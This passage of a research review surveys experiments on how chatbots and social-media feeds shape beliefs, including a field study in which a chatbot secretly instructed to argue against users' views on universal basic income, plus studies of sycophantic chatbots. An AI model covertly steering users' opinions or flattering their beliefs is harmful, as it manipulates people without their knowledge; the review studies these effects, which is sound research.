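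Forgetting is a likely reason that corrections lose their effect. In *You don't have to tell a story!*, average memory scores were 81% in an immediate test and 62% in a delayed one, and corrections had less effect after the delay. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that belief in false headlines rose again after a correction, but stayed lower than belief in uncorrected headlines. The most durable corrections labelled both the false detail and the true one. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found no sign that corrections increase reliance on the false claim, even after a week.

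Attitude changes that chatbots induce also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about two fifths of the original change remained a month after participants had a political conversation with GPT-4o. By comparison, about two thirds of the effect of Chan and colleagues' chatbot on false memories remained after a week, and the reductions in conspiracy belief that Costello, Pennycook and Rand achieved in 2024 persisted for two months.

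The studies used different intervals and measured very different things, so these figures might suggest but don't establish that factual beliefs outlast attitudes. The most durable change was also a move toward the truth, which later experience would tend to support. A false belief might fade faster as people come across contrary evidence, or last if they never do. Researchers can't ethically settle this by misleading people about something important and not correcting them for two months. The false memories that Chan and colleagues followed for a week concerned details of a stranger's robbery, which participants had little reason to think about again.

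A false claim can also change people's attitudes even if they don't believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in two countries in which viewers mostly recognized that videos of politicians were fake but still thought less of those politicians afterwards. If the same happens with chatbots, a correction could remove a false belief but leave the resentment or admiration that came with it.

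### Corrections outside the laboratory

Researchers corrected the AI-made errors described here in the same session, knowing exactly what participants had read or heard. The same was true of the follow-up chats in the conspiracy experiments. Ordinary users seldom get such help. A developer can fix a fault in its chatbot without contacting the people who received wrong answers, and may not know who they are. Those users then have to find a correction elsewhere and recognise that it applies to something the chatbot said weeks earlier. If the belief grew over many chats, they also need another explanation for whatever it seemed to explain, and may by then have lost touch with the people most likely to help, as Torres had.

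## Field experiments with chatbots in ordinary use

Most of the experiments so far recruited people for the very conversation that might change their minds. They measure how persuasive a chatbot is once it has somebody's attention, but in ordinary use the subject may never come up. The average effect on a chatbot's users depends on both:

average effect on all users = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

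In a survey experiment, the share of participants reached by the treatment is close to 100%, because the researchers arrange the conversation. In a field experiment, people use the system more or less as they normally would, so the share reached is part of the result. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect across everyone assigned to a treatment, including people it never reached.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

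For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and studied 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota who used it. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. They had four weeks to get used to the service before the main experiment began.

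For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the participants used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every person with no conditions attached. The instruction told the chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view of UBI when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. The chatbot could add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. It was not allowed to bring UBI into unrelated conversations, unlike Grok, which in May 2025 brought claims about South Africa into chats about baseball.

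The other 1,738 people had an unmodified version. The researchers paid participants for each week they had at least ten conversations, but let them choose the topics. In the final survey, 632 of those with the unmodified version had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

The outcome was an index of three questions about guaranteed income, such as whether the government should pay every adult about $1,500 a month.

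| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion toward the chatbot's side (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share of people on the chatbot's side of the $1,500 proposal (percentage points) | 1 (may be chance) | 21 |
| Typical number of words mentioning UBI, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
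| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues registered in advance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.069. None of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment showed a detectable effect.

### From everyone assigned to those reached

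The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, in all versions. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

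People in this group had an average of about 65 conversations each. If every conversation had had the same 3.4% chance of a mention, roughly 90% of the group would have encountered one. Only 60% did, so the mentions were concentrated among certain people, presumably those who used the chatbot most or often asked it about money and work.

By one automated count, participants had about 18 conversations each in which UBI could have come up, but the covert chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of them. A pushier instruction would have reached more people, but with a greater risk of discovery.

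A mention was not always an argument, because the chatbot sometimes hedged. Among people who answered the final survey, having the covert version raised the share who had heard at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the covert instruction affected people only through those arguments, then

0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached

so the effect on those reached was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 SD. Had those people moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, which is five times what the study found. Rarity therefore explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion. The remaining factor of five arose because the covert arguments did much less to the people who heard them.

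### Why the covert arguments did so little

One likely reason is that a couple of sentences about UBI in a chat about household budgets are a much weaker treatment than the sustained, fact-filled arguments that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive.

Timing may matter as much, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended, whereas people in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks before the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up UBI within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD for those reached, which is two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Among those with an opening in the previous seven days, the covert effect was 0.059 SD. These comparisons are only suggestive, because who is included depends on how people used the chatbot.

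If opinions fade this quickly, the lasting difference is smaller than the tenfold ratio suggests. At the rate of fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found, the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD would have fallen to about 0.15 SD after a month, roughly four times the covert effect. A second survey four weeks after the first would have tested this, but Velez and colleagues cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

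They also looked for a dose effect, meaning that people who heard more arguments would be persuaded more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to hear an average of 1.87 persuasive arguments, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. However, the test could easily have missed a dose effect because the overall effect was so small. Even if each argument had added the same amount, the expected difference between the two groups would have been only about 0.03 SD.

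In a separate experiment before the launch, one conversation with either of the service's two models moved opinions on universal basic income by at least 0.56 standard deviations.

### A side test on social media

During the first four weeks, the researchers ran another test on the same service. The chatbot argued to some participants that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss the subject, which makes the test closer to a survey experiment than to ordinary use. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later, then between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the chatbot's instructions, it was 0.03 SD and indistinguishable from zero.

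One of the five survey items comes close to measuring a factual belief: "Scientists agree that social media is harmful for mental health." Agreement was 0.187 SD lower among people who had used the one-sided version, and it was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. This is rare evidence that a chatbot's slant can change what people think the science says for as long as two months. But the research on social media and mental health is mixed, so people who became less sure that scientists agree may have become more accurate, and the result is not evidence of a false belief. The researchers had not preregistered this test, and at each survey between a third and a half of the participants did not respond.

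### Whether users noticed

Participants given the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased (0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD for each). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that steered its users this way could lose some of them.

But the evidence for that commercial cost is weak. Trust in the service did not fall, and people with the covert version sent about as many messages as everyone else. Participants were paid to have ten conversations a week, which may have kept them using the service, so the study can't show whether unpaid users would have left. A shift of 0.13 SD could also occur even if most people noticed nothing.

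The instruction worked better when the chatbot argued for UBI than when it argued against it. Both versions used the same template, but the chatbot raised UBI more often when arguing for it, and its arguments against often began by conceding the policy's benefits. The estimated effect was 0.057 SD on opponents and 0.022 SD on supporters, although that comparison was not planned. A company trying to push users toward one side might therefore find this easier with its model for some causes than for others.

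### How often politics comes up

Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because everyday conversations offer many chances to bring it up. On their service, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. For Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the share of conversations counted as political varies a great deal with the definition of politics and the date. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* sorts conversations from April and May 2026 by main topic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers a week in late September and counts any conversation that touches on politics, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day.

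| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics or public records as the main topic | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asks whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics | about 10% |
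| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

Election conversations were about ten times as common on Election Day as six weeks earlier. Free Systems found a smaller rise in states that held primaries in May, where the share of political conversations grew by about 20% relative to states that voted later. Velez and colleagues' treatment ended in September, before the period when a chatbot would have had the most chances to influence voters.

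Conversations about an election can be a small share of all chatbot conversations and still involve many people, because one person may have dozens of chats a week and only one about the election. Luettgau and colleagues' survey of British voters suggests this pattern.

Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, but they were much more likely to want help deciding when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests. If Kidd and Birhane are right that people are easiest to influence when they are unsure, a slanted or mistaken answer would have the most effect in these contests, but no field experiment has tested this.

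### Opinions, not false beliefs

Velez and colleagues measured opinions about policy, which is the main limit of their experiment for the study of false beliefs. They did not test whether people picked up mistaken ideas about what UBI costs or what trials of it have found. The experiment matters here because it measured reach, which is needed to estimate how many people a chatbot misleads.

Velez and colleagues name other limits, some of which could have inflated the effect and others reduced it. Several features probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, politicians across the spectrum have endorsed similar ideas, and the payments and added economic prompts created openings for persuasion. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

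Other features of the experiment may have led it to underestimate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade or feed it biased sources. Participants had used the service for only about four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They were recruited by emailing 4.97 million voters and were more politically engaged than voters in general.

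### Why sycophancy differs

Covert persuasion is possible only when a suitable topic comes up, and it then has to work against the user's own view. With a sycophantic chatbot, the user supplies both the topic and the belief. Someone who suspects that a colleague is plotting against them will say so, perhaps every evening. A lack of opportunities is therefore less likely to keep the average effect of sycophancy small.

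Users also have less reason to object to a chatbot that agrees with them. Some people found even the restrained covert version biased, while Rathje and colleagues' participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. The commercial penalty that Velez and colleagues describe may therefore not apply to sycophantic chatbots.

A chatbot that reaches many people may still have only a small effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about three minutes with a sycophantic chatbot made people more confident in their initial leaning than they would have been without a chat, but it did not push the decisions of people with opposite leanings further apart. The covert persuasion experiment can't show what months of agreement would do, because its chatbot never deliberately agreed with anyone.

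### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, most of which involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody.

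In earlier studies, people often took neutral replies as approval. To address this, the neutral version used a second pass by the model to remove affirming language from its replies before users saw them.

People who used the sycophantic version came to feel more understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others.

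Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of participants' beliefs, but the closest outcomes they did measure show little sign of growing distortion. People who used the sycophantic version were no more certain of their perspectives than those who used the neutral one, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. They also did not rate themselves significantly more favourably relative to the average person than the neutral group did. Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after brief chats on different subjects.

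These null results don't rule out a delusional spiral, because the chatbot kept no memory between sessions and the preset topics kept participants from repeatedly returning to the same suspicion. In the simulations of Chandra and colleagues, confidence builds up because the user and chatbot stay on one disputed fact.

A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests an indirect risk. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had already talked their problem through enough, and expected a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, evidence from outside the chat brings an entrenched user back. Someone who feels less need to talk to a friend could lose some of that evidence, though the experiment didn't measure whom people went on to talk to.

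### Chatbots that remember the user

Many commercial chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which could make them more sycophantic. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received no information about the user.

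As the days went by, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to these changes. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can't separate the effect of repeated use from that of answering the same questions five times.

Akbulut and colleagues tested for over-reliance, though they did not measure the accuracy of beliefs either. After the last session, people listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy from an AI assistant's 20 suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised chatbot copied no more of the impossible suggestions than people who had not. This is weak evidence about belief, because the researchers offered a bonus for each plausible use and no penalty for a wrong one, so people had reason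 to copy even suggestions they doubted.

The researchers leave open what happens when a chatbot both remembers the user and tends to agree. Such a chatbot could shape its answers to a worldview the user revealed weeks earlier. Experiments of this size could also easily miss the worst outcomes. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 1,422 people had the covert version. If covert persuasion or sycophancy caused a severe delusion in one user out of 10,000, a group of that size would probably not include a single case.

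## Experiments and audits on recommendation feeds

A recommender chooses every post or video on the user's screen, so unlike the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment, it doesn't have to wait for a suitable subject to come up. How those choices affect people's beliefs is a harder question.

### How accurate posts can give a false picture

A feed can mislead people even if none of its posts are false. Suppose a social network has 1,000 users, and 30 of them write only hostile posts. They post three times a day while everyone else posts once, so 90 of each day's 1,060 posts are hostile, or about 8.5%. Hostile posts also draw more replies, so a recommender that ranks by predicted engagement might show each one 2.7 times as often as an ordinary post. Hostile posts would then fill 20% of the average feed. A reader who takes the feed for a fair sample of the users will think that 20%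 of them are hostile, nearly seven times the true figure of 3%.

The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds in the feed = odds among users × posting ratio × ranking ratio

In this example, the odds that a post in the feed is hostile are 3/97 × 3 × 2.7, or about 1 to 4, so 20% of the feed is hostile. Only the last factor, 2.7, comes from the recommender. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, would still be 8.5% hostile, and the reader would still overestimate hostility by a factor of nearly three.

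As with Chandra and colleagues' selective chatbot, each item is genuine, but the reader has the wrong idea of how it was chosen.

### Beliefs about other people's hostility

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, tested whether readers correctly judge the outrage behind a single post. They used software to find Twitter users who had just posted about a contentious political subject, such as a Supreme Court nomination, and messaged them within 15 minutes to ask how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the posts and estimated the writers' outrage. In each of three studies, readers overestimated outrage by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not overestimate happiness.

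The gap could arise because readers see anger that isn't there, or because authors write more angrily than they feel. The more people used social media to learn about politics, the more they overestimated outrage, but the correlation was only about 0.2 and doesn't show that the feeds caused the overestimation.

Two further experiments tested how people judge a whole network. Brady and colleagues built two artificial feeds from the tweets they had collected. The people who wrote the tweets had reported the same average outrage in both feeds, but one feed consisted of tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate. People who saw that feed rated the network's collective outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for the other. Other readers who saw the overestimated tweets individually had rated them at 5.30 on average, so the error grew when people judged the network as a whole. In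 the second experiment, people who saw the overestimated tweets also thought the network felt colder toward the opposing political side, rating its warmth at 16 out of 100, compared with 48 for the other feed. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reproduced all the reported effects after correcting an error that had duplicated some of the data.

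The experiments show that a feed can distort people's perception of a group, but Brady and colleagues chose the tweets to make the two feeds differ as much as possible in this respect, and did not test the effect of Twitter's own ranking. They also had true outrage figures only for individual authors, not for a whole network.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, compared people's guesses with a true figure for a whole platform. They explained to participants how earlier researchers had identified severely toxic comments on Reddit, then asked what share of active accounts had posted at least one in 18 months. Across three studies with 1,090 Americans, the average guess was 41%, and the actual share was 3.1%. Participants also thought 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with 8.5% in the study they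 had read about.

The size of the Reddit error depends on the definition of toxic. The 3.1% figure is based only on comments that software predicted nine out of ten people would find severely toxic. If the threshold is lowered to five out of ten, the actual share rises to 33.1%, and the overestimate shrinks from 38 percentage points to 8. But misunderstanding the definition probably doesn't explain the error. In the second study, 185 people sorted sample comments into toxic and non-toxic with high accuracy, yet all but eight of them overestimated the share of accounts that post such comments.

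It is less clear that feeds cause this misperception. Lee and colleagues found no significant relationship between how accurately people guessed and how much time they spent on Reddit or on social media in general. If engagement ranking were the main cause, heavy users should guess less accurately. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups of all kinds, and news coverage of online abuse may have led even non-users to overestimate how common it is.

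Participants guessed that the accounts with toxic comments produced 38% of everything on Reddit, close to the true 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may perceive the amount of toxic material roughly correctly but overestimate how many accounts post it. But the 33% includes all the harmless comments from those accounts, so it doesn't measure how much toxic material readers see.

In an experiment with 611 people, those who learned the true figures felt more positive than a control group, saw somewhat less moral decline in the United States, and were less likely to underestimate how many other people want less harmful content. They did not become less cynical or more trusting of people in general.

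### What ranking adds

To isolate the recommender's share of the distortion, researchers have to compare its feed with one that doesn't use it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

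The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the newest tweets (0.47 SD), and the difference was larger among political tweets (0.75 SD). They also expressed more hostility toward the political side their author opposed, whether or not the reader was on that side (0.24 SD). People said they felt worse about their own political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets than after reading the newest ones (0.17 SD). They also wanted to see the algorithm's political tweets less (0.18 SD), so it wasn't simply giving people the political tweets they wanted.

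These results support half of the mechanism, because ranking by engagement did make the sample angrier. Milli and colleagues did not ask participants how common they thought hostility was among Twitter users, so the evidence for the other half comes from the experiments of Brady and Lee and their colleagues. No study described here has changed people's real feeds and then measured whether they misjudged how many others were hostile.

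Letting users choose what they see wouldn't necessarily make the sample fairer. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of X (formerly Twitter), found that the algorithmic timeline showed people less news than the chronological one, but that the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. An algorithm can therefore make a feed angrier overall while improving the small part of it that is news.

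### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers have tested political effects more thoroughly. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The researchers had expected this to reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but neither their polarisation nor their political knowledge changed significantly.

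A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects of some may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, targeted one kind of post. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify political posts in their feeds that expressed several forms of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, opposition to cooperating with them, or approval of political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For seven days, the extension moved them far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

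People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. The true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice these estimates. The extension cut exposure to these posts by 91% in the first group but raised it by only 23% in the second, so the similar size of the two effects is hard to explain if every post does equal harm. Effects on anger and sadness were detectable while people were scrolling but not in the survey afterwards.

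In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's own algorithm on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Within this group, people assigned to the algorithm ended up 0.12 SD more conservative than those who kept the chronological feed, on an index of policy priorities and views of current events. For example, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off made no detectable difference.

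The accounts that people follow help explain this asymmetry. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced, so much of its influence stays in the feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in participants' chronological feeds and 11% in their algorithmic ones, while political activists supplied 22% and 27% respectively. People newly exposed to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

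The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways that the researchers could not measure. They were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but a trait like the desire for control might still contribute to it. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and it depends on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023. Another platform, or X under other management, might have the opposite effect or none.

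In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to a total of five videos. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, while others saw two from each side. Viewing lasted 23 minutes on average. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their views, even though the experiments could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 toward the conservative side, both in the same experiment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a fixed sequence of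 videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and found no detectable polarising effect.

| Platform and change | Participants | Length | Main result | Measured factual knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological feed | Consenting US users, 2020 | 3 months | No significant change in polarisation or knowledge | Yes |
| Twitter: algorithm's tweets compared with the newest | 806 | One survey session | Felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side after the algorithm's tweets | No |
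| X: fewer or more hostile political posts | 1,256 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party | No |
| X: algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on, no detectable change when switched off | No |
| Imitation YouTube: slanted suggestions | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes | Mostly no detectable change in views | No |

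The positive results therefore all concern feelings and opinions. Gauthier and colleagues' questions about the investigations came closest to measuring a factual belief. Some people who objected to the investigations described them as an attempt to stop Trump's campaign, which is partly a claim about prosecutors' motives. But the researchers did not test whether anyone became worse informed about the cases.

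### Factual knowledge

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a second experiment from the 2020 election, in which researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about the news than users whose feeds kept reshares. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, puts the number of participants at about 23,000 and quotes Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, as concluding that reshares make people more knowledgeable.

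This result is an average across everything participants read, so some people may still have picked up false claims from reshared posts. The researchers also caution that it may not generalise to all Facebook users. Even so, it is a reason not to infer false beliefs from exposure alone. Removing the untrustworthy posts also removed even more ordinary news, and on balance participants knew less.

Survey findings are less favourable to social media. Van Aelst (2026) used a survey of 18 Western countries and found that people who get news from social media and messaging apps typically know less about politics and hold more misperceptions, whereas people who use traditional news media know more. But people who follow politics closely may prefer newspapers and public broadcasters, which could explain the difference even if feeds had no effect. The survey also compares social media with other news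 sources, while the reshares experiment compared one Facebook feed with another that contained less news. The two findings are compatible, because a feed can leave people better informed than no news would but worse informed than a newspaper would.

Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news. The nudges had no detectable effect on the users' attitudes and did not detectably improve the accuracy of their beliefs.

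### Separating the algorithm from the user

When a heavy YouTube user watches mostly far-right videos, the algorithm may have led them to those videos or they may have sought them out. Viewing records can't show which happened, because they contain what people watched but not what they would have watched without recommendations. Audits use automated accounts, often called sock puppets or bots, to record what the algorithm recommends, but a bot that clicks on every suggestion doesn't show what a real person would have chosen.

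Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They started from the browsing records of real Americans between October 2021 and December 2022 and picked 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from the rare people who watched a lot of far-right material. For each history, the procedure was as follows:

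1. Four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three ignored the person's history from then on. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from those suggestions, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

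Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by how partisan its channel was and compared the bots:

user's own preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the algorithm would have supplied, and a negative result would mean the reverse.

The result was positive on average and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. There was little difference for people with centrist histories. In a related test, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from beside the video within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the far-right history was. They lingered on the homepage, especially after a long history.

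So YouTube's recommendations in those years seem to have moderated what extreme users watched, at least compared with their own choices. But the comparison probably understates the algorithm's influence. A person's real viewing history includes videos that YouTube recommended, and those recommendations may have helped form the taste that the method counts as the person's own. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar effect on X, where people kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them. A bot that clicks at random also can't represent someone who always picks the most extreme suggestion.

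Liu and colleagues describe another audit, which used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. The two findings can both be true, because an algorithm can recommend extreme videos to people with extreme viewing histories and still recommend fewer than those people would find on their own.

Audits of this kind help to test causation, because a recommender didn't cause a false belief that somebody acquired from a channel they sought out. They don't measure beliefs or accuracy, and a video's partisanship doesn't show whether it is accurate. YouTube had also changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the audit can't show whether earlier fears of radicalisation were justified.

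### The dispute over null results

Several of the largest experiments found no effect on political attitudes, and researchers disagree about how much this shows. One objection is that the treatments were too short. Liu and colleagues reply that 23 minutes is long for the field. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and some very short political videos have measurably changed attitudes. Their own experiments could also detect persuasion, because political moderates' views depended on whether they began with a liberal or a conservative video.

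A bigger weakness may be that the slanted suggestions changed people's viewing so little. They raised the share of like-minded videos chosen by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Since each person made at most four choices, that is between a quarter and a half of one video. This is good evidence that a modest change in recommendations does little in one sitting, but not evidence of what thousands of recommendations do over several years. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they could have missed effects on a small, vulnerable group.

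Small effects could in principle add up. If a feed moved people by 0.02 SD a year, none of these experiments could detect the effect, yet it would reach 0.2 SD after a decade if nothing faded. The chatbot experiments suggest that much of a typical attitude change fades within weeks, so multiplying the yearly effect by ten would overestimate the total. But a daily feed keeps renewing its influence, which experiments with one-off treatments can't measure.

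Guess and colleagues' experiment lasted three months, much longer than 23 minutes, but they only switched the algorithm off. The asymmetry on X suggests that such an experiment could show no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's views when they first joined. This explanation is plausible for Facebook but unproven, because nobody has run the corresponding experiment there of switching the algorithm on for people who had never used it.

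Another objection is that these experiments miss effects on the whole network. When researchers change the feed of one user in a thousand, everyone else keeps writing for the old algorithm. If ranking by engagement teaches people to write angrier posts, users in the treatment group will still read those posts, but in a different order. Comparing the two groups then misses any harm they share. Milli and colleagues make this point about Guess and colleagues' experiment, but it also applies to Milli and colleagues' own experiment, because the "newest tweets" in their comparison came from people who had learned what the algorithm rewards.

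Simulations can give some idea of what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), giving all users a chronological feed reduces retweets by 1.5 per user on average, although it increases them in about a third of the months. Attention also spreads more evenly among the accounts that people already retweet. But the model only redistributes attention, so it doesn't address whether people would write calmer posts. It also estimates engagement rather than beliefs.

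The last objection applies only to the 2020 studies. In early November, while the experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed to push down untrustworthy election news. Courthouse News reports an analysis by Chhandak Bagchi, Przemek Grabowicz and others, who estimate that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. The control group was therefore using an unusually cautious algorithm for part of the study. This could make Facebook's ordinary algorithm look better than it was, particularly in how much untrustworthy content it showed. Nobody measured beliefs under the ordinary algorithm at the time, so it is unknown whether the changes also hid an effect on beliefs. The reshares experiment ran during the same election, so its control group may have had the same problem.

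Facebook's feed has kept changing since then. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed posts from 40 news organisations and found that users' reactions to news fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to other pages rose. Reactions to news recovered after Meta reversed its policy in 2025, especially for low-quality sources. An experiment on the 2020 feed is therefore weak evidence about the present one. Researchers who work without a platform's cooperation avoid some conflicts of interest but still face this problem. Gauthier and colleagues point out that X could have altered its algorithm during their study without their knowing.

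### Short videos and language-model rankers

The experiments above mostly involved written posts or ordinary YouTube videos. Feeds of short videos, such as TikTok's, may work differently. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long a user would watch each video and whether they would like it or comment on it. If such a feed depends less on the accounts people follow, the carry-over that Gauthier and colleagues found on X might be weaker. But viewing time is a more passive signal than a follow or a reply, so users may have less control over what they see.

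Language models let platforms rank posts by what they say. An ordinary recommender ranks posts mainly by what people click on, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension used a language model to classify the content of each post. It could therefore promote or demote a particular kind of political message on a live feed, without help from X. A platform could use the same method to favour accurate posts or those of its preferred party. Users might not notice in either case, since 74% of the study's participants reported no effect on their experience of X.

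## Generated propaganda: reader experiments and documented campaigns

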